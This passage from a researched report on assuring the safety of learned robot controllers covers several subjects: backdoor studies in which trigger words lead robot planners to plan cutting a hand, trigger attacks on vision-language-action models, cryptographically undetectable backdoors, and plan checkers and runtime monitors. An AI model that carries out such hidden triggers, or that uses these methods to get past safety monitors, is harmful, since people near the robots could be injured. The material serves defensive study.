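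The team built planners on seven open language models and trained them on household tasks, with two trigger words for each planner. A trigger was supposed to produce three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. When the instruction contained a trigger, the planners produced 97.3% to 100% of these steps. Without a trigger, they scored 99.4% to 100% for avoiding harmful steps. A useless but harmless plan would also score 100%, so the team ran plans for six tasks in a simulated home. The table gives the average share that succeeded when the instructions contained no trigger.

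| Language model | Planner without backdoor | Planner with backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-J-6B | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A buyer who compared these averages would have chosen the backdoored planner every time. Results for single tasks varied much more. With the DeepSeek model, the backdoored planner's success rate was lower for petting the cat (36.9% against 73.8%) but higher for relaxing on the sofa (84.0% against 53.6%). Two planners trained without a backdoor might also differ like this, so a tester could not infer much from these differences.

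The physical trial was far more limited. A UR5e arm with a gripper, mounted on a wheeled Segway base, worked at a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When told to serve an apple, with the trigger word "herical" added, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. (Popular Science gives the trigger as "CF".) Al Nahian and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not state how many attempts they made, so it shows that a real robot can carry out the harmful plan, but not how reliably.

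The team tested only domestic tasks and could not test proprietary models. The attacker must also train the soft prompt or supply its training data, and later get the trigger into an instruction. That last step may be easy if the robot obeys anyone who speaks to it.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A planner of this kind writes its plan in words, so another program can read the plan before the robot acts. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, built by members of the same group. A second language model judges the plan one step at a time. It ignores objects that the plan doesn't involve and keeps a record of how each step changes the surroundings. The record matters when steps that look harmless by themselves cause harm together, as when a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and, several steps later, throws the box away.

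The researchers wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand and inserted them into ordinary household plans, sometimes scattering the harmful steps among harmless ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
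|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but raised many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, 31% of the plans it flagged were harmless, compared with 7% for the simpler method. The judges flagged steps that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA substantially raised recall for three other models, which missed many harmful plans when given the whole plan at once. With that simpler method, recall was 78.7% for LLaMA3.3-70B, 53.2% for Mixtral-8x22B and 50.7% for Phi-4. The better method depends on the judge, and newer models than these six may do better with either.

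False alarms would be a larger problem in service, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If a robot makes 200 plans a day, the judge will raise about six false alarms daily. If one plan in 100,000 is harmful, the judge will raise a correct alarm only about once every 18 months, and by then staff will probably have stopped reading the alarms.

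Shiqi Zhang, who worked on both studies, told Gadget that the defence is "reasonably accurate". That fairly describes the results on the hand-written plans, but Altaweel and colleagues do not report a test on plans from MuTRAP. Their six categories of harm include fire, poisoning and harm to animals, but not direct injury to a person, though any competent judge would probably flag a step as blatant as "cut hand". The defence also depends on the judge being trustworthy, which is a weak assumption if the same supplier provides both the judge and the planner.

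### Triggers in models that produce motion directly

A vision-language-action model maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to motion commands. It does not have to write a plan, so a judge like PROTEA may have nothing to read.

*BadVLA* (2025) reports backdoors in OpenVLA, an open model of this type, which controlled a simulated robot arm. The triggers were a block of pixels in the image, a red mug and a red stick. The compromised models completed 93% to 100% of their tasks without a trigger and 0% to 5% with one. The unaltered model completed at least 93% of its tasks with the same objects in view, so the objects alone did not make the tasks hard.

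Those triggers only had to make the robot fail. Making it carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker is harder. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this with a trigger that combined a word in the instruction with an object in view. The attack succeeded in 58.4% of simulated trials on average, ranging from 75% with OpenVLA to 48% with another model, π0-fast. On one set of tasks, the rate with OpenVLA was only 19%. On a physical Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, it was 50%. The difference between causing a failure and controlling the robot's movements matters less to someone standing in a warehouse aisle, because a heavy robot that simply fails can also hurt them.

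A backdoor can survive when buyers retrain a general model on examples of their own tasks, as they often do. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that retraining changes some parts of a model 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and that a backdoor confined to the stable parts usually survives. After retraining on clean data, their compromised OpenVLA models still completed 92% to 98% of simulated tasks without the trigger and only 0% to 5% with it. On a physical Franka arm, the attack scored 79.8% on a measure that combines failure when the trigger is present and normal performance when it is absent.

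The backdoor from *BadVLA* scored only 36.6% on the physical arm after the same retraining. But *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor withstands retraining, so whether a backdoor survives seems to depend on how the owner retrains. Retraining will remove some backdoors, but the owner has no easy way to know whether it has removed a particular one.

In all these studies, researchers planted backdoors in their own copies of models. Their results are good evidence that such attacks can work, but they don't indicate how common backdoors are in robots on sale.

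### Why random testing misses a planted trigger

Suppose a trigger consists of three words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible triggers. A tester who tries a million different sequences at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. For an even chance, the tester would have to try half the sequences, which would take nearly 16 years at 1,000 tests a second.

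Accidental faults are much easier to find than hidden triggers because they turn up in ordinary use. If a warehouse robot fails to detect one person in 1,000, a test with 3,000 typical encounters has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A fault too rare to appear in a long test will also be rare in service. A three-word trigger phrase might never occur by chance either, but an attacker can say it as soon as the robot is deployed.

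Real backdoors may respond to more than their exact triggers. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained a planner with ten triggers chosen in the conventional way, other words set off the harmful response in up to 71.6% of cases. Their own method of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5%. Even at that rate, a tester who added a random word to each of 100 instructions would have a 92% chance of seeing the harmful response at least once, if every word had the same independent chance of causing it. This test takes little enough effort to be worth running, although it would not find a more exact trigger.

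A tester who has the weights can also use programs that search for inputs likely to produce a suspicious output. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, tried one such program on language models whose backdoors required several pieces of text to appear together. The inputs it proposed were enough to reconstruct the trigger rule for triggers with up to eight pieces, but mostly not for those with ten. The program was also given the output to look for. A buyer of a warehouse robot generally doesn't know the harmful output in advance, since it could be any dangerous movement.

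### Triggers that nobody planted

Networks also acquire triggers by accident, when an irrelevant feature of the training data happens to accompany the right answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin demonstrated this in 2016 when they trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow, and the program learned to recognise the snow.

If everyone in the warehouse robot's training images wore a reflective vest, its detector might have learned to recognise vests instead of people. Visitors without vests would then be in danger. If they account for 1% of encounters, the robot meets two of them a day, and 3,000 realistic test encounters would include about 30. The tests would expose the fault unless the maker gave every test subject a vest. Realistic tests are a good way to catch accidental triggers, but they do little to catch a planted trigger that its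 designer chose to be rare.

Training could also accidentally give a controller something like Volkswagen's test mode, so that it behaves well only when it sees the test hall's floor markings. A few trials in the warehouse would probably reveal this. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that some language models can often recognise when they are being tested, but the robot studies described here did not examine whether a robot's controller can do the same.

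### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can find. They call a test efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "person" and "no person".

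One theorem applies to testers who can submit inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. This is unproved, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, for every training procedure, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient tester of this kind can distinguish from an honest one. The trainer can change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly, but the tester cannot find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

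The construction uses digital signatures, like those that protect software releases. The classifier treats one part of its input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so an inspector who found the checking mechanism in the weights still could not activate the backdoor. Each message needs its own signature, so blocking one recorded trigger does not block the others.

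Another theorem covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers, so that training sets only the output weights. The malicious trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern but otherwise follows the agreed procedure exactly. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, as the proof assumes, then no efficient program can tell the altered network from one trained honestly.

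Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one other simple type of network, but not for the deep networks that control today's robots. Their theorems also do not imply that every backdoor is hard to find. The trigger words in MuTRAP, for instance, lack this protection. An attacker must also get the signature to a physical robot intact, which is possible with a typed instruction but harder through a camera, because a camera adds noise to every image. The attacker could partly overcome this with error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair small errors in a message.

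### What a buyer can still do

The theorems limit detection, but a buyer can still try to prevent backdoors or reduce the harm they cause. The most direct way to prevent them is to control the training, either by doing it in-house or by requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran an agreed program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since altering them is enough to plant a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The proof works best when the supplier only provides computing power, because a supplier hired for its expertise normally chooses the training method too.

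Controlling the training data is less demanding, and tampering with training examples may be all an outsider can do. Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of those examples cannot have the cryptographic protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A secret rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way, because if training can install a rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it.

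In one of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger depended on a list of 16 numbers. When the rule used only one secret position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule used all 16 numbers, neither side did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until after an accident. The proof also doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly.

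Retraining is a less certain remedy, as the experiments by Zhou and colleagues show. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a trainer can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that standard retraining never changes its weights. An owner would probably notice that such a network cannot learn anything new. The backdoors of Zhou and colleagues are more worrying in practice because the models that contain them still learn the owner's tasks.

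The buyer can also add random noise to several copies of the input and average the outputs. This neutralises triggers that depend on changes much smaller than the noise. It would not help against the purple crate, which is a large change to the image, and enough noise to hide the crate might hide people too.

A separate braking program with its own laser scanner still works if all these measures fail. The purple crate may make the learned controller request full speed towards a person, but the program will apply the brakes. The program prevents only the harms that its rule covers. For example, a rule about stopping distances would not make it safe to give a kitchen robot a knife.

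## Keeping the match after deployment

The warehouse robot may match its tested version exactly on the day it arrives and differ from it within months, as the maker sends new software, the brakes wear, and staff move the shelves. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of what justifies relying on a robot, that a claim about a robot can lapse without an obvious failure. The owner therefore has to work out which evidence each change invalidates and limit the harm from changes nobody has noticed.

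### Which evidence each change invalidates

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that usually still applies |
|---|---|---|
| New controller software | Encounter tests and proofs about the old program | Braking measurements |
| Continued learning in service | Encounter and detection tests, after every change to the weights | Braking measurements, and the proof of a separate braking program |
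| New or recalibrated sensor | Tests of detection and measured distance | Braking measurements |
| Worn brakes or tyres | Stopping distances, and any proof that assumes stronger braking | Detection tests |
| New task or heavier load | Stopping distances, and tests of whether the load stays in place | Tests of whether the scanner detects people |
| New surroundings | The contact rate, because the mix of encounters has changed | Proofs, if their assumptions hold in the new place |

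A small calibration error can make a robot misjudge how far away a person is. Suppose a robot calculates this distance from the angle at which a camera 1 m above the floor sees the person's feet. At 3 m, the feet appear 18.4 degrees below the horizontal. If a technician refits the camera so that it measures this angle as one degree too small, the robot calculates a distance of 3.19 m. The technician could find the mistake in a minute by putting a mannequin on a marked spot and comparing the robot's reading with the known distance.

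Wear is slower and easier to predict. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the robot needs at least 2.5 m/s² of braking to stop from full speed within 0.9 m. If new brakes achieve 3.0 m/s² on a clean floor and lose 0.1 m/s² each month, they reach that limit after five months. Ordinary stops may not reveal the decline, because the controller usually brakes gently and can compensate for worn pads by pressing harder. The warehouse therefore needs to test full-force stops regularly with a full load. Replacing the pads when braking falls to 2.7 m/s² leaves a margin of two months.

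Continued learning is the hardest change to keep up with. A robot that adjusts its weights every night has at most 200 encounters on record under its current controller. By the rule of three, even a day without contact is consistent with an average of up to three contacts a day. It is safer to fix the weights, collect data in service, retrain the controller elsewhere and release the result as an ordinary update. This makes the robot adapt more slowly but allows each version to be tested.

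A change in surroundings can invalidate test evidence even if the robot stays the same. If the warehouse opens a collection counter and customers bring children into the aisles, the 3,000 test encounters with adult staff no longer represent those the robot has now.

### Releasing an update

To work out what an update affects, engineers should first list the changed files and settings, then every component that uses their output, then every test and proof that depended on those components. A correction to the map display may need only a few tests, but a new method of predicting where people will walk affects when the robot brakes, so engineers need to repeat the encounter tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a better average benchmark score is not enough reason to release an update.

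Alongside those tests, engineers should rerun every case that has caused a problem before. Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015), notes on a seminar by Michael Wagner, suggests building a "dictionary" of inputs and outputs over time so that old errors do not return.

New software can run on a working robot without controlling it. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described this for factory equipment in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. The new program receives live data and calculates commands, which the system monitors but does not use. Once the output has settled, the system switches control to the new program. Until then, the old controller still determines what the robot does, so the trial can't show what the new program's commands would have led to. For example, if the new program would have braked later, nobody learns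 how close the robot would have come to a person in its path.

Next, the maker might update two of the warehouse's eight robots for a month. They would meet about 12,000 people, too few to show that contacts are rare. The trial is much better at detecting changes in things engineers can measure at every stop. If stopping distances typically vary by about 5 cm, the difference between two averages of 200 stops has a standard error of only 0.5 cm, so a change of 2 cm would be clear within a day. Engineers should also compare the longest stops, since these can get worse while the average improves. They should swap robots between aisles too, or they may mistake the effect of a dusty floor for an effect of the software.

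The old version must remain available, and somebody should test going back to it. At Knight Capital, staff made the failure worse by removing the new code. Going back can also conflict with secure start-up, which should refuse old releases with known weaknesses, so the maker has to decide before the release which older version the chip will still accept. If a security fix is too urgent for a month's trial, the warehouse can disconnect the robots that are still waiting for it.

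### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and along its left side while children were getting off, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October.

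Waymo explained the fault in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

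The update thus made an older feature misfire. Engineers who tested only the new prediction method might have found nothing wrong. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July, but a fault introduced in the August release could not have appeared during those miles.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known instance of the problem on 22 September, and in October engineers analysing a rise in such events identified the cause. The company released a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The faulty version had been in wide use for about seven weeks when the first cars received the fix. NHTSA estimates that the fleet drives about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 14 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

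Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. Correcting the August fault could hardly have prevented this, because the wrong answer came from a person.

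In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not end the behaviour, but it may have made it rarer. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. The period since may include several times as many school weeks, so most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even at a lower rate. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later ones.

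Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and there are fewer chances for school-related violations when schools close for the summer.

Waymo has sometimes restricted its cars before a fix was ready. NHTSA (2026) records that when the cars risked driving into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a remedy. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company stopped using freeways in November 2026 while it worked on a fault involving closed lanes, though California had already barred its cars from the state's freeways. A warehouse can likewise close an aisle to the robot or lower the robot's speed until a fix is ready.

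### A simple controller that takes over in time

Checks will miss some changes, so a robot also needs protection while it is moving. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the robot's behaviour during operation and can intervene. Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, one of the best-known designs, to let factories replace software safely while equipment was running.

Factories often relied on several computers that ran the same program and voted on the output. Sha and colleagues explain why this does not protect against a bad update. If engineers update one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, so even a good change has no effect. If they update two and the new program has a bug, those two outvote the computer still running the old program, and the faulty output is used.

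Simplex instead combines a complex controller with a simple, trusted one and monitors the state of the machine. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over before the machine leaves the states from which it can recover. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, observes that a monitor often cannot tell whether a command is correct. But it can work out whether the machine could still recover afterwards, so it rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest.

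For the warehouse robot, the simple controller only has to brake. When the robot is at full speed on the warehouse floor, the controller must take over at least 1.20 m from a person. If it took over at 0.75 m, which is the braking distance alone, the robot would travel 0.45 m before the brakes engaged, then hit the person at about 1.16 m/s.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control rules of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. In an earlier demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited visitors to put any bugs they liked into software that was balancing an upside-down pendulum. They report that the visitors' changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse, though they don't state how many people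 tried.

### Checking reality against the proved model

A proof of the stopping rule assumes a minimum deceleration and a person who stands still. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, which derives monitors from such a proof. Some monitors check the controller's commands, as in VeriPhy, which builds on ModelPlex. Others check whether the robot and its surroundings still behave as the model allows.

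*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the basic condition as ⟨α⟩Υ⁺. Here α is one cycle of the model, made up of one control decision and the motion that follows, and Υ⁺ requires the cycle to end in the newly measured state. The formula is true if at least one permitted cycle leads from the previous measurement to the new one. ModelPlex converts the formula into ordinary arithmetic that the robot can calculate in every cycle, and proves that the conversion is correct.

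Suppose the robot brakes fully from 1.5 m/s. If the brakes achieve the assumed deceleration of 1.5 m/s², its speed must be 1.35 m/s or less after a tenth of a second. A reading of 1.40 m/s implies a deceleration of only 1.0 m/s², so the proof no longer applies. The monitor's warning may come too late for the person in front of the robot, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. It still helps the next person if the monitor lowers the speed limit before the robot moves off again.

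The same method can detect that somebody is walking towards the robot. If the robot moves at a steady 1.25 m/s, its distance to a person standing still shrinks by 12.5 cm in a tenth of a second. If the person approaches at 1.5 m/s, the distance shrinks by 27.5 cm. The monitor also has to allow for sensor error. If each distance measurement could be wrong by 2 cm, a measured change of up to 16.5 cm could still come from a person standing still. The monitor could then miss a slow approach of 0.4 m/s over one interval, but would easily detect the approach over a full second.

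Platzer also describes putting such monitors around controllers that learn by trial and error. When the system leaves the conditions the model describes well, the software tries to steer it back.

### Changing a command as little as necessary

A Simplex monitor replaces an unsafe command entirely, while a safety filter changes it only as much as needed to make it safe. If the warehouse robot's controller requests 1.5 m/s and a left turn, the filter might reduce the speed to 1.25 m/s and leave the turn unchanged.

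In narrow aisles, the robot reacts to people at 0.9 m, so the filter has to keep its stopping distance below that. Setting vT + v²/(2b) = D and solving for the speed gives

v = √(b²T² + 2bD) − bT

where T is the delay, b the deceleration and D the available distance. On the slippery warehouse floor, T = 0.3 s, b = 1.5 m/s² and D = 0.9 m. The square root is √(0.2025 + 2.7) ≈ 1.70, and bT is 0.45, so the highest permitted speed is about 1.25 m/s. The filter passes on the requested speed or this limit, whichever is lower.

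| Delay | Deceleration | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 3.0 m/s² | 1.50 m/s (the robot's top speed) |
| 0.3 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.39 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.25 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.07 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 1.06 m/s |

The filter needs current measurements of the delay and the deceleration. For deceleration, it could use the lowest value from recent full-force stops on each part of the floor. It should also subtract possible scanner error from D. Allowing 10 cm for this error lowers the speed limit to 1.16 m/s.

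This limit protects only people who are standing still. From 1.25 m/s, the robot takes about 1.1 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.7 m in that time. To stop before that person reaches it, the robot would have to react when they are 2.6 m away. If it could not react until they were 0.9 m away, it would have to move at no more than 0.32 m/s, which is probably too slow to be useful.

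Robots with many joints need a more general filter. Engineers often define a quantity h that is positive in safe states, such as the spare distance left after a full stop. They require dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a chosen constant, and the filter picks the permitted command closest to the requested one. With γ = 2 per second, a spare distance of 1 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s, but one of 0.1 m at only 0.2 m/s. The robot therefore slows gradually as it approaches the limit.

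A filter can also hide a deteriorating controller, because the robot stays safe while the filter corrects more and more of the controller's commands. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats frequent filter activity as a sign of shrinking safety margins, so maintenance staff should see how often the filter intervenes.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Checking speed against a formula is relatively simple. Other monitors are meant to detect when a learned controller is about to fail, for example from unfamiliar images or patterns inside the network. They calculate a warning score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

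One method is to set the threshold at the highest score recorded across n normal runs. If later normal runs resemble the recorded ones, the chance that the next one exceeds the threshold is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 recorded encounters, the warehouse could expect up to two false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month would take about 6,000 recorded encounters. A new floor or lamp can make ordinary encounters look unfamiliar and cause more false alarms.

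A higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Gu, Ju and colleagues faced this trade-off in 2025 with SAFE, a failure detector they tested on learned controllers in simulation and on physical robot arms. If an alarm comes too late for the warehouse robot to brake, it is no more useful than no alarm.

Missed failures are harder to measure than false alarms because real failures are rare. Testers can cause some failures deliberately, by covering a sensor or delaying its data. If they introduce 20 faults and the monitor detects them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence.

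A buyer should ask for the number of false alarms per day, the share of deliberately introduced faults that were detected, and how much warning there was before the robot could no longer stop. For each condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. For braking, the specification might be that wheel speed is read 100 times a second, a deceleration below 1.5 m/s² lowers the speed limit before the robot moves again, and the shift supervisor must inspect the floor.

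### Shared parts and robots that cannot simply stop

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the controller is subject to the same sensor errors. If the scanner misses someone leaning out from a shelf, both programs will register the aisle as empty. Speed readings can also be wrong. When the wheels lock on a wet patch, a wheel sensor reads zero although the robot is still sliding. A monitor using that reading would calculate that the robot had stopped almost instantly, and might raise the speed limit. A separate motion sensor or the change in distance measured by the scanner would reveal the error.

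A monitor that shares a computer with the complex software stops working if that computer freezes. It then meets none of Sha's three requirements, which are that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults it is designed for. One remedy is a brake that stays open only while the monitor sends it a signal every tenth of a second, so the robot stops if the signal is lost. Sha's group also proposed building the simple controller into a programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

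For some robots, stopping suddenly is dangerous. A walking robot that cuts power to its legs in mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped to avoid. It has to reach a stable stance first, so its monitor must intervene early enough to allow that. Before stopping, a care robot holding a patient may need to lower the patient gently, and a robot arm holding a hazardous object may need to put it down.

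A monitor can instead alert a person to help, but people react too slowly to prevent most collisions and can make mistakes even when they have time. In the Austin case, the car waited for an answer but received a wrong one. A warehouse that relies on remote assistants should test them too, with realistic camera views and workloads.

### Tamper-resistant logs

After an accident, investigators need to know which software was running, what the sensors measured, what the controller requested and what the monitor changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends also recording near misses, unexpected stops and human corrections, because these can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The maker, the warehouse operator or an intruder may have reasons to alter the record.

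A hash chain makes alterations detectable. When the robot writes record n, it calculates

L_n = H(L_(n−1) ‖ record n)

where H is a hash function and L_(n−1) is the previous result. Changing or removing an old record changes every later value. An intruder who controls the robot could recalculate the whole chain, so the robot must regularly send the latest value to someone else, such as an insurer. A SHA-256 value every minute comes to only 46 kilobytes a day. If the values stop arriving, that is itself a reason to investigate.

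The chain protects records only after the robot has sent a value that covers them. Malware can still write a false speed into the log, and the chain will preserve that false speed. The braking processor should therefore keep its own log from its own sensors.

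## Deciding whether to accept the robot

A warehouse operator who has done every check may have a test log, a proof of the stopping rule, a list of hashes and a maintenance plan, but still has to decide whether to let the robot work among people. A safety case helps with that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### The parts of a safety case

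A safety case breaks a claim about the robot into smaller claims. It gives evidence for each one and an argument that together they are enough to support the original claim. It should also list the doubts that would defeat it, with an answer to each.

The claim has to be narrow enough to check, and "this robot is safe" is too broad. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends naming the software versions, the tasks, the robot's body and tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the robot, and how much risk is acceptable.

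The claim should also cover usefulness, since a robot could stay safe by never moving. The same survey proposes a safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the warehouse robot attempts 1,000 deliveries. It completes 940 safely, completes 12 by driving through a closed aisle, and stops safely without delivering in the remaining 48. It has completed 95.2% of its deliveries, but its safe-success rate is 94.0%.

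People sometimes write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. A list of doubts makes it harder to justify a decision this way, but only if someone outside the project reads the list.

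### A short case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse wants to use the robot in its wide main aisles. The claim might be that this robot, in the configuration the laboratory tested, will touch a person less than once a year on average while the robot is moving. The claim applies when the robot travels at up to 1.5 m/s on a clean floor, among adults who stand still or walk at up to 1.5 m/s.

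On that floor the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more after a delay of at most 0.3 seconds. From full speed it travels 0.90 m in the 0.9 seconds it takes to stop, while a person walking towards it covers 1.35 m, so it must react when the person is 2.25 m away. The maker sets the distance to 2.4 m, which allows for 10 cm of scanner error.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it | Answer |
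|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects people at 2.4 m | 438,000 varied detection trials without a miss | Someone steps out from behind a shelf, closer than 2.4 m | Barriers let people enter only at crossings with a clear view |
| The robot stops in time after detecting someone | A proof that covers walking people, and braking measurements | The brakes wear | Regular full-force stops, with a limit for replacing the pads |
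| The delivered robot is the tested one | Hashes read from the delivered robot | An update changes it | The maker repeats the affected tests before each update |
| Nobody can override the brakes remotely | A separate braking processor with a short list of inputs | It accepts firmware from the network | It accepts firmware only through a cable inside a locked panel |

Dividing the claim lets testers check detection without staging a complete encounter every time, provided the proof and the measurements cover stopping. They can move a mannequin to a new position every ten seconds and check whether the scanner detects it. At 200 encounters a day, 219,000 trials without a miss would support a claim of fewer than one missed person a year. But missed detections would then use up the whole allowance of one contact. Limiting them to half that allowance takes 438,000 trials, or about 51 days of continuous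 testing. The mannequins must vary in clothing, posture and position, or the trials will mostly repeat one another.

The most serious doubt about the argument is that the robot may be able to hit someone in a way that nobody listed. Only the 3,000 complete encounters test for unlisted causes, and their results are compatible with up to 73 contacts a year. The case for accepting the robot therefore depends on judging that the list is nearly complete. The warehouse can improve that judgment by asking engineers from outside the company to look for missing causes, and it can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with one robot.

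### Three decisions

If all this evidence exists, the warehouse can reasonably accept the robot for the main aisles. It should write down the tested configuration and the changes that would end the acceptance, such as an untested update or a new entrance for customers.

The warehouse may also want to use the robot on its dusty loading dock and in its narrow aisles, where braking can fall to 1.5 m/s². The distances in this table are for a person walking towards the robot.

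| Area | Weakest braking | Robot reacts at | Distance needed at 1.5 m/s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisles | 2.5 m/s² | 2.4 m | 2.25 m | Accept at full speed |
| Loading dock | 1.5 m/s² | 2.4 m | 3.15 m | Accept at up to 1.1 m/s |
| Narrow aisles | 1.5 m/s² | 0.9 m | 3.15 m | Accept only while people are kept out |

At 1.1 m/s, the robot needs 2.28 m on the dock, which just fits within the 2.3 m left after scanner error. In the narrow aisles it would have to slow to about 0.25 m/s, so closing them to people is more practical.

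The braking processor should enforce the speed limit, and a gate should close the narrow aisles. A notice asking staff to be careful is a much weaker limit. Devitt and colleagues report that the law requires companies to reduce risk by engineering before they rely on human behaviour.

Suppose the maker states only that 3,000 encounters passed without contact, with no list of test cases and no hash, and the learned controller is the robot's only source of distance measurements. The warehouse should refuse the robot because it can't tell which robot the record describes or what the record covers, even though it hasn't found that the robot is dangerous. It should name the evidence that would change its decision, including the tested configuration's hash, the test cases, braking measurements from the dock and an independent measurement of distance. A good maker may already have most of this evidence,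 and the warehouse shouldn't accept a discount or a longer warranty instead.

### What robot standards require

A standard is a document in which experts set out requirements or guidance. Companies can generally choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract makes it binding.

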